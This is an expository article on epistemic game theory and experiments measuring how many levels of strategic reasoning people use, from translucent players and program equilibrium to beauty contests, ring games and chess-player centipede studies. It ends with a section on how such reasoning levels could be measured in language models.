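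Halpern and Pass then replace common belief in rationality with a stronger condition. Everyone is rational, each player believes that the others would still be rational even if she switched strategies, and so on. If players think that nobody would respond to a switch, only the rationalizable strategies remain, so both defect in the Dilemma. If they may think anything about the responses, the condition rules out a strategy only when its best possible payoff is lower than another strategy's worst, and the same test then applies to the strategies that remain. In the Dilemma, cooperating can earn 3 and defecting can earn as little as 1, so cooperating survives. Defecting survives too, so all four outcomes are possible.

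In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2014) make more definite predictions by introducing two probabilities. Suppose Ann intends to cooperate and thinks Bob will cooperate with probability β. She also thinks that if she switched to defecting, he would notice with probability α and defect in return. Defecting therefore lowers her probability that he cooperates from β to (1 − α)β. With the payoffs above, cooperating is rational if αβ is at least 1/3. If β is 0.8, for example, α has to be at least 5/12, or about 42%.

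When cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b, the condition is αβb ≥ c. (The payoffs above fit this pattern, with b = 3 and c = 1, after adding 1 to every payoff.) Consistent with this, people in experiments cooperate more when the benefit is larger and the cost is smaller. In one experiment, the benefit was ten times the cost, so the condition required αβ to be only 0.1 or more, and close to 80% of people cooperated.

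Translucency could also explain a puzzling result that Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky reported in 1992. About 90% of people defected when they knew what the other player had chosen, but only 63% did when they didn't know. If defecting is better whatever the other player does, not knowing should make no difference. But once Ann knows what Bob has chosen, she no longer has to worry that he might detect her plan and respond to it.

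The weakness of this explanation is that players in these experiments are usually anonymous and use computers, so nobody can sense their guilt. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people bring beliefs from everyday life into the laboratory, where those beliefs are arguably out of place. They mention experiments in which pictures of watching eyes made people more generous, but nobody had measured α directly. They acknowledge that an older theory, in which people care about total welfare and whoever is worst off, predicts the same patterns in the games they study. So the evidence is consistent with translucency but doesn't show that people cooperate because of it.

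### Perfect prediction

Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015), in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, take the one-boxer's view of games in which players move in turn and see every move. Each player assumes that the others have correctly foreseen her choice, and that they would have foreseen a different choice just as well. So if she had been going to choose differently, the players before her might have acted differently too. The players look for an outcome that would still come about if everyone knew it in advance. They find it with two rules:

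- An outcome is impossible if some player, foreseeing it, would leave the path to it for a branch where every remaining outcome is better for her.
- A player takes a branch if all its remaining outcomes are better for her than any remaining outcome elsewhere.

Fourny and colleagues prove that when no player is indifferent between two outcomes, exactly one outcome survives, and no other outcome is better for both players. In the centipede game, for example, Bob can't stop at the second turn, because Ann would have foreseen it and stopped at the first. So both go on, and Ann stops at the third turn, with payoffs of 4 and 3 instead of the 2 and 1 that backward induction gives.

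The theory doesn't cover a Dilemma in which the players choose at the same time. If Ann chooses first and Bob sees her choice, the rules lead to a surprising result:

1. Ann can't cooperate while Bob defects. She would get 0, and if she foresaw this she would defect, which pays at least 1.
2. Both can't defect. Ann would get 1, and if she foresaw this she would cooperate, which now guarantees her 3.
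3. The remaining outcomes are mutual cooperation, which gives Ann 3, and the one in which only Bob cooperates, which gives her 4. So she defects.
4. Bob cooperates and gets 0.

Bob can see that Ann has defected, and he could get a payoff of 1 by defecting too. He cooperates because he reasons that if he were going to defect, she would have foreseen it and cooperated. This is like looking into Newcomb's closed box, finding it empty, and taking only that box. Even someone who would take one box without looking may find this hard to accept. So perfect prediction doesn't always lead to mutual cooperation. Ann does best because Bob reasons about how she would have responded to him, while she has no earlier player to consider.

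### Programs that read each other

Players who act through computer programs can depend on each other without evidential reasoning. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that takes the other player's program as input and picks a move. Suppose Ann's program cooperates if Bob's program is identical to it, and otherwise defects. If Bob submits the same program, both cooperate and each get 3. If he submits anything else, Ann's program defects and he gets at most 1. Neither can gain by submitting a different program, so this pair is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, which Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium.

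Ann's program is an input to Bob's, so her choice of program causally affects his move. A causal decision theorist can therefore submit the cooperating program. Defecting still dominates cooperating as a single move, but the players are choosing programs, and an exact copy of the cooperating program does better against it than a program that always defects. Comparing the two programs' texts also avoids the endless mutual simulation that Binmore's machines ran into.

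The comparison is fragile, because two programs that do the same thing but differ by one character will defect against each other. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* discusses a more tolerant program, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other player will. Two of these programs might seem likely to wait for each other forever, but in an idealised version with no limit on the search for proofs, they cooperate:

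1. Suppose there were a proof that both cooperate.
2. Each program would find it, learn that the other cooperates, and cooperate itself.
3. So the programs' proof system can establish that if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both do.
4. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a system that can establish this about a statement can also prove the statement itself.
5. So there is a proof that both cooperate, and both do.

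Program equilibrium doesn't determine what happens in the Dilemma either. Tennenholtz proved that any achievable pair of average payoffs can result if each player gets at least the payoff the other can hold them to, which is 1 here. Both programs may defect, or Ann's may cooperate half the time while Bob's always cooperates, which gives her 3.5 and him 1.5. He can't improve on this if her program defects whenever his is not the expected one.

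The players must also be unable to change their programs after submitting them. If Ann could read Bob's program, see that it would cooperate with hers, and then replace hers with one that defects while his still responded to the old text, she would get 4. If Bob could do the same, they would be back in the original Dilemma.

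## How many levels people and language models use

A theorist can give Ann any number of levels of belief about Bob, but an experimenter has to infer her reasoning from her choices. Many experiments on this question use some version of the game in which players try to guess two thirds of the average guess, and most researchers interpret the results with models in which people stop reasoning after a few steps.

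In 1936, before these experiments, the economist John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the prettiest faces from a page of photographs, and the reader whose picks come closest to the average preference wins. A reader who wants to win guesses what the others will pick instead of following her own taste, while they do the same. Keynes believed that some people reasoned to the fourth or fifth degree or beyond. Experimenters still call their number-guessing games beauty contests after this competition.

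### Level-k players

In a level-k model, a level-0 player does not reason about the others. Modellers usually assume that he picks at random, or that he picks whatever option stands out. A level-1 player best-replies to level-0 players, a level-2 player best-replies to level-1 players, and so on. Suppose many people each pick a number from 0 to 100, and the target is two thirds of the average. The levels then guess as follows:

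- Level 0 picks 50 on average.
- Level 1 picks two thirds of 50, which is 33.3.
- Level 2 picks two thirds of 33.3, which is 22.2.
- Level 3 picks 14.8.

Level k picks 50 × (2/3)^k, if we ignore the small effect of a player's own number on the average. Crawford (2024) notes in *Strategic Thinking* that level-0 players may exist only in the minds of level-1 players.

A level-k player holds k − 1 orders of belief in rationality, plus the assumption that the reasoning starts from random choices. A level-1 player is rational but thinks that the others choose at random. A level-2 player believes that the others are rational and expect random choices. Without the assumption about random choices, the beliefs in rationality only cap what a player can pick. In the game where each of two players loses the square of the distance from their target, a rational player who believes that the other is rational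 can pick anything up to 44.4, while a level-2 player picks 22.2.

A single low guess is therefore weak evidence of how a player reasoned. If Ann picks 22, she may be a level-2 player. She may instead have ruled out numbers above 66.7 because no sensible person would pick them, treated the rest as equally likely, and taken two thirds of their average of 33.3, which is also about 22. Or she may have heard that people usually guess about 33 and taken two thirds of that, without thinking about anyone's rationality. A high guess can be stronger evidence. In the squared-distance game, a rational player who picks 60 cannot be certain that the other player is rational.

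### Nagel's contests

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, had groups of 15 to 18 people play for four rounds. The target was half the average in some groups, two thirds in others and four thirds in the rest. In each round, the person closest to the target won 20 German marks (about $13), and everyone else got nothing. After each round, the players saw all the chosen numbers.

This way of paying people changes the theory. Suppose Ann is in a group of 15 and is certain that the other 14 will all pick 100. The target is then about 66, and she wins the whole prize with 90 just as she would with 66.7. So 90 is a best reply to that belief, which means it is only weakly dominated by 66.7, not strictly dominated. To get from 100 down to 0, we have to remove weakly dominated numbers repeatedly, which requires caution as well as beliefs about rationality. A guess of 90 is therefore only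 incautious here, though it would be irrational in the squared-distance game.

Nobody picked 0 in the first round when the target was half or two thirds of the average. In the two-thirds groups, the average guess was 36.7, and 10% of people picked numbers above 67. Almost half of the guesses were close to what a level-1 or level-2 player would pick, and at most a tenth were at level 3 or beyond. People guessed lower when the target was half the average, with a median of 17, so they were not just picking at random.

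The best number to pick in the two-thirds groups would have been about 25. Someone who worked out the equilibrium and picked 0 would have lost, and an ideally rational player who knew her opponents would have guessed close to what a level-2 player guesses. The theorems about ideal players only describe what follows if the players are rational, cautious and sufficiently sure of each other. The results don't refute the theorems, but they show that at least one of these conditions failed. A forecaster who assumed they all held would have been badly wrong about the first round.

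Guesses moved closer to equilibrium in later rounds. In one group whose target was two-thirds of the average, the average guess fell from 39.7 to 28.6, 20.2 and then 16.7. When the target was half the average, more than half of the guesses were below 1 by the fourth round. Nagel found little sign that people were learning to reason more deeply. Measured from the previous round's average instead of from 50, the most common depth stayed at two steps. A simpler rule explained the changes better. People whose guess had been too high a fraction of the previous average tended to choose a lower fraction next time, and people whose fraction had been too low tended to choose a higher one. About 73% of the changes fitted this rule. Groups can therefore approach equilibrium through experience without anyone reasoning more deeply.

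### Players who expect a mixture

A level-2 player believes that everyone else is at level 1, which is an odd thing to be certain of. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, assume instead that a player who takes k steps expects to face a mixture of players who take fewer. She knows the true relative proportions of these players but ignores anyone who takes as many steps as she does or more. The number of steps players take follows a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts, which is determined entirely by the average number of steps.

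If that average is 1.5, the model gives these guesses for a two-thirds contest with many players:

| Steps | Share of players | Average they expect | Their guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | none | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 50 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 40 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 35.9 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 34.3 | 22.8 |

A two-step player, for example, thinks that 40% of the others take no steps and 60% take one, so she expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40. Further steps soon make little difference to a player's guess, because the players who take few or no steps keep the expected average up. The whole group should average about 33.5. According to Camerer and colleagues, groups in experiments usually average between 20 and 35.

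Across 24 data sets from such contests, the median estimate was 1.61 steps, and values between 1 and 2 fitted nearly 100 various games. Results from some of these games appear to support equilibrium. In one, people decide at the same time whether to enter a market that has room for only a certain number of firms, and about the right number enter, even on the first try. The model also predicts this, so good coordination doesn't prove that people reason through every step.

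Crawford objects that an average of 1.5 steps implies that 22% of people do not reason at all, while researchers who model mistakes separately usually find almost no one at level 0. He also objects that a player has to know how deeply the population thinks to form her expectations, which is a lot to ask of someone whose own reasoning is so limited. He judges that the two models fit about equally well.

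The model also fails in a contest with only two players. If only the closer player wins, the lower number always wins because it is always nearer to two thirds of the average. So picking 0 is weakly dominant, and everyone who reasons even one step should do it. In the experiments that Camerer and colleagues cite, more people picked 0 with two players than with three, but far fewer than the model predicts. Many people apparently kept guessing what the other player would do when they didn't need to.

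### Which rule do people follow?

To find out whether people best-reply step by step or remove dominated options, an experimenter needs games in which the two methods give different answers. Crawford and Miguel Costa-Gomes designed 16 of them for an experiment that they published in 2006. In one, Ann picks a number from 300 to 500 and aims for 0.7 times Bob's number. Bob picks a number from 100 to 900 and aims for 1.5 times Ann's. Each earns more the closer they come to their own target. Bob's guess depends on his method:

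- *Level 1.* He expects Ann to average 400, so he picks 600.
- *Level 2.* He expects Ann to be at level 1. She would then expect 500 from him and pick 350, so he picks 525.
- *One round of removal.* None of Ann's numbers is dominated, since each is 0.7 times something he could pick. If he treats them all as equally likely, he expects 400 and picks 600.
- *Equilibrium.* He picks 750 and Ann picks 500. Removing dominated numbers takes 22 rounds to get there.

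Each participant played all 16 games without learning how the others had played, and the pattern of their guesses could help identify the rule they were following. Of the 88 people in the main part of the experiment, 43 matched one rule exactly in at least seven games. Twenty of these were at level 1, twelve at level 2 and three at level 3, and eight made the equilibrium guesses. Few if any people removed dominated numbers and then best-replied to the rest. Crawford concludes that people's choices survive a few rounds of this elimination as a by-product of reasoning step by step from a naive starting point. The other 45 participants followed their rules less exactly, but the estimates for them gave roughly similar proportions.

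### A game that invites more steps

People may stop reasoning early in number contests because the arithmetic is tedious or the starting point is unclear. Arad and Rubinstein designed a game without these obstacles in *The 11–20 Money Request Game* (2012). Two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets another 20.

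The obvious starting point is 20, the most a player can get for certain. The best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on. Every request is a best reply to some other request (20 is the best reply to 11), so common belief in rationality doesn't rule out any of them, and a low request is not evidence of how many orders of belief a player holds. In equilibrium, players randomise over requests from 15 to 20, each of which earns 20 on average. For 19 to earn that much, the other player must request 20 with probability 5%, since 19 + 0.05 × 20 = 20, and the remaining probabilities follow in the same way.

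Arad and Rubinstein tried this on 108 economics students in Tel Aviv who had not studied game theory. The last column below shows what each request would have earned on average against these students.

| Request | Equilibrium | Students | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 6% | 20.0 |
| 19 | 10% | 12% | 20.2 |
| 18 | 15% | 30% | 20.4 |
| 17 | 20% | 32% | 23.0 |
| 16 | 25% | 6% | 22.4 |
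| 15 | 25% | 1% | 16.2 |
| 11 to 14 | 0% | 13% | at most 14.2 |

Nearly three quarters of the students picked 17, 18 or 19, which are one to three steps below 20. Arad and Rubinstein asked them to explain their choices. Almost all who picked these numbers described reasoning step by step, and only one student described a fourth step. Those who asked for less than 17 mostly said they were guessing. In a variant, a player who requested 20 also got the bonus if the other requested 11, which made 20 more attractive as a starting point. Arad and Rubinstein found that this did not make people reason more deeply.

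Someone who expected this group to behave as it did would also have stopped at 17, so stopping at the third step should not be treated as a failure to take a fourth.

### Ring games

All these estimates depend on a guess about where people start. Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher‐Order Rationality*, found a way to measure orders of belief without one, by changing one player's payoffs and seeing who reacts. A two-player example from Friedenberg, Kets and Kneeland (2016), in *Bounded Reasoning*, shows how it works. Ann has a strictly dominant strategy, which is a in the first game and c in the second. Bob's payoffs are the same in both:

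| | Ann: a | Ann: b | Ann: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bob: a** | 20 | 14 | 8 |
| **Bob: b** | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| **Bob: c** | 0 | 16 | 16 |

If Bob doesn't think about Ann's payoffs, he has no reason to play the two games differently. If he is certain that she is rational, he picks a in the first game and b in the second.

Kneeland's games have four players in a ring. Each player's payoff depends on their own choice and the next player's, and the last player has a dominant strategy. Changing the last player's payoffs doesn't change anyone else's. The third player should still react to the change if she believes the last is rational. The second should react if he also believes that the third believes this, and the first needs one more order of belief to react.

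In Kneeland's data, 93% of people were rational, 71% were also certain that others were rational, 44% held at least two orders of belief in others' rationality, and 22% held three or more. If we count rationality itself as one level, as level-k models do, the average is at least 2.3 levels, somewhat more than the 1.5 steps of Camerer and colleagues. Some theorems need many more orders of belief. The argument against taking the risk after 17 messages in the mail game, for example, needed 33.

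A person's measured level also depends on the game. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2020) warn in *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games* that the choice of game can distort the measured order of rationality. Chen, Fong and Lin (2024) report in *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control* that Cerigioni and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.10 between people's levels in ring games and in beauty contests. If levels measured a fixed mental capacity, the correlation should be much higher.

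### Limited ability or low expectations

Ann may stop after two steps because she can't manage a third, or because she thinks Bob won't take a second. Friedenberg and colleagues tried to tell these two cases apart in Kneeland's data. Suppose Bob thinks there is an 80% chance that Ann is rational and a 20% chance that she follows a private rule about lucky numbers, which leads her to pick c in the first game and b in the second. He should still pick a in the first game. In the second, b earns him 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 18 = 14.8 on average and c earns him 16, so he should pick c. His choice changes with Ann's payoffs, so he is thinking about how she decides. But he doesn't choose as he would if he were certain she was rational, so Kneeland's measure would count him among those who reason less.

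Friedenberg and colleagues found that 47% of the people who appeared to hold at most one order of belief in rationality could reason further about how others choose. They estimated that 38% of participants could reason through at least four levels, and that just over half of these people were confident in others' rationality to fewer levels than that. So a low measured level often reflects doubt about others' rationality, and that doubt may well be justified.

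Chen and colleagues tried to remove the doubt by having participants play ring games and two-person guessing games against computers they knew were fully rational. In a second condition, the same people played against choices that humans had made earlier. People reached higher levels against the computers and were more likely to choose the equilibrium. Their levels were also somewhat more stable. Against the computers, 38% had the same level in both kinds of game, about 6 percentage points more than chance would produce, while against the human choices the agreement was no better than chance. Even against the computers, most people's levels changed with the game.

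Ability limits how many levels some people can use. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Ciril Bosch-Rosa and Thomas Meissner in which each person played both sides of a guessing contest and collected both payoffs. Nobody had to predict an opponent, yet 69% failed to find the equilibrium, which would have earned them the most. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Ye Jin, which used ring games in which players moved in turn. Jin found that about half of the people in the middle levels had reached the limit of their ability. In Chen and colleagues' own experiment, people who did better on tests of cognitive reflection and backward induction had higher levels, but those with better short-term memory did not.

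### Do people look down the ladder at all?

In level-k and cognitive hierarchy models, everyone thinks that the others reason less than they do. Ann may instead suspect that Bob is cleverer than she is. She could then be sure that he is rational and still have no idea what he will do. Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2025), in *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?*, designed an experiment to detect this. Ann plays two games, and in the first the payoffs are as follows, with hers listed first:

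| | Bob: A | Bob: B | Bob: C | Bob: D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: a** | 0, 12 | 12, 14 | 13, 12 | 11, 8 |
| **Ann: b** | 4, 0 | 14, 0 | 0, 16 | 6, 4 |
| **Ann: c** | 10, 16 | 0, 5 | 11, 0 | 12, 0 |
| **Ann: d** | 13, 7 | 8, 11 | 6, 10 | 0, 12 |

If Bob looks only at his own payoffs, he picks C, which has both the highest average and the highest maximum. Ann's best reply to C is a, Bob's best reply to a is B, Ann's best reply to B is b, and Bob's best reply to b is C again. So if Ann reasons step by step, she expects Bob to pick B or C, and she expects to get more than 12. But if she knows only that Bob is rational, she can't exclude A or D, because each is his best reply to something. If she thinks his four options are equally likely, her best choice is a, which earns her 9 on average.

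In the second game, Bob has a strictly dominant strategy, and Ann gets exactly 12 if she counts on him to use it. So whatever her attitude to risk, Ann should prefer the first game if she reasons step by step, and may prefer the second if she trusts Bob to be rational but can't predict him.

Halevy and colleagues had 235 students in Toronto choose a strategy in each game, then measured how much they valued each game by offering them sure amounts of money instead of playing. They analyzed only the choices that suggested strategic thinking in the second game. In 55% of these, the student valued the second game at least as much as the first, contrary to what the step-by-step models predict. Among students who seemed confident that their opponent was rational, the figure was 64%.

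Some of these cases may be artefacts of the 25-cent steps between the sure amounts, because the 29 choices that valued both games at $12.25 could have come from step-by-step reasoners. If we count all of them that way, the figures fall to 47% and 49%, which still leaves about half of the choices outside the models. Most students treated the opponent the same way whether the opponent was an undergraduate or a doctoral student in economics.

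These results are more favorable to epistemic game theory than the low numbers from guessing contests. They suggest that many people reason roughly as Bernheim's players do, but not through many levels. These people believe that the other person is rational and allow for any choice consistent with that, without assuming that the other person thinks in a particular way.

### Chess players and the centipede

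In most experiments with the centipede game, few players stop at the first turn, although backward induction requires it. An early study by Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey found that about 5% did. Chess players practise looking ahead, so they seem the most likely to stop. In *Field centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) found that 69% of highly ranked chess players stopped immediately, and every grandmaster did.

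Levitt, List and Sadoff (*Checkmate*, 2009) then recruited 206 players at two American chess tournaments and found almost the opposite. Only 3.9% of the games ended at the first turn, and none of the 16 grandmasters who moved first stopped there.

Levitt and colleagues also tested whether their players could reason backwards, using a game called race to 100. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins. A player who brings the total to 90 will win, because the other must leave it between 91 and 99. The same reasoning applies to 80, 70 and so on down to 10, which the second player can always reach. This method wins against anyone, so beliefs about the opponent don't matter. Nearly 60% of the chess players played the race perfectly, and none of them stopped at the first turn of the centipede. They continued about 84% of the time, much like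 players who were bad at the race.

So a player who goes on may still be able to reason backwards. In Levitt and colleagues' version, Ann gets $4 by stopping at once. If she goes on, she gets $2 if Bob stops and can get $16 if he doesn't. Her expected payoff is higher if she goes on, as long as she thinks there is more than a 1/7 chance that he will too. Against players who rarely stopped, going on was probably the better choice.

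Expectations could also explain the grandmasters who stopped, since each would be right to stop if he was nearly certain that the other would. But this does not explain why grandmasters expected that in one experiment and not in the other. Levitt and colleagues kept their players anonymous, although the players probably assumed that their opponents were also at the tournament. Palacios-Huerta and Volij told their players that they were facing other chess players, and found that chess players stopped less often against students. This difference in information seems too small to account for all of the grandmasters stopping at the first move in one experiment and none in the other, so the conflict remains unexplained.

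### Measuring levels in a language model

All of these results come from people, mostly students, so they don't show how many levels a language model uses. An experimenter can give a model the same games by typing in the rules, but its answers are harder to interpret than a student's.

A language model's training data probably includes discussions of these games. If the model answers 0 in the two-thirds contest, it may be repeating the textbook solution, and if it answers 22, it may be repeating a typical experimental result. Neither answer would show that it had predicted what other players would do. Games with unusual targets and limits, like those of Costa-Gomes and Crawford, are a better test because the model has to work out the answer. Ring games are better still, because an experimenter can change only a distant player's payoffs and see whether the model's choice changes.

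A second reason is that depth of reasoning is probably not what limits models. A current model can easily multiply 50 by two thirds several times, so the more interesting question is whether it stops at the right step for its opponents. In the two-thirds contest with a large group, the best guess is about 33 against people who choose at random, about 25 against players like Nagel's, and 0 against opponents who have all worked out the equilibrium. A model that always answers 0 reasons deeply but predicts badly, and one that always answers 25 may just be imitating people. To test this, an experimenter would have to describe several kinds of opponent, as Chen and colleagues did with their computers and human choices, and check that the model's guesses change in the right direction and by roughly the right amount.

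A model's level is also harder to infer when its opponents are copies of it, because its own choice is then evidence of theirs. If all the copies are certain to give the same answer in a two-thirds contest, they tie whatever number they choose, so a choice of 50 would not show that the model was at level 0.

A language model can give different answers to the same question, and a small change in the instructions may change them further. A spread of answers therefore describes its level of reasoning better than a single number does, and a newer version of the model would need to be tested again.
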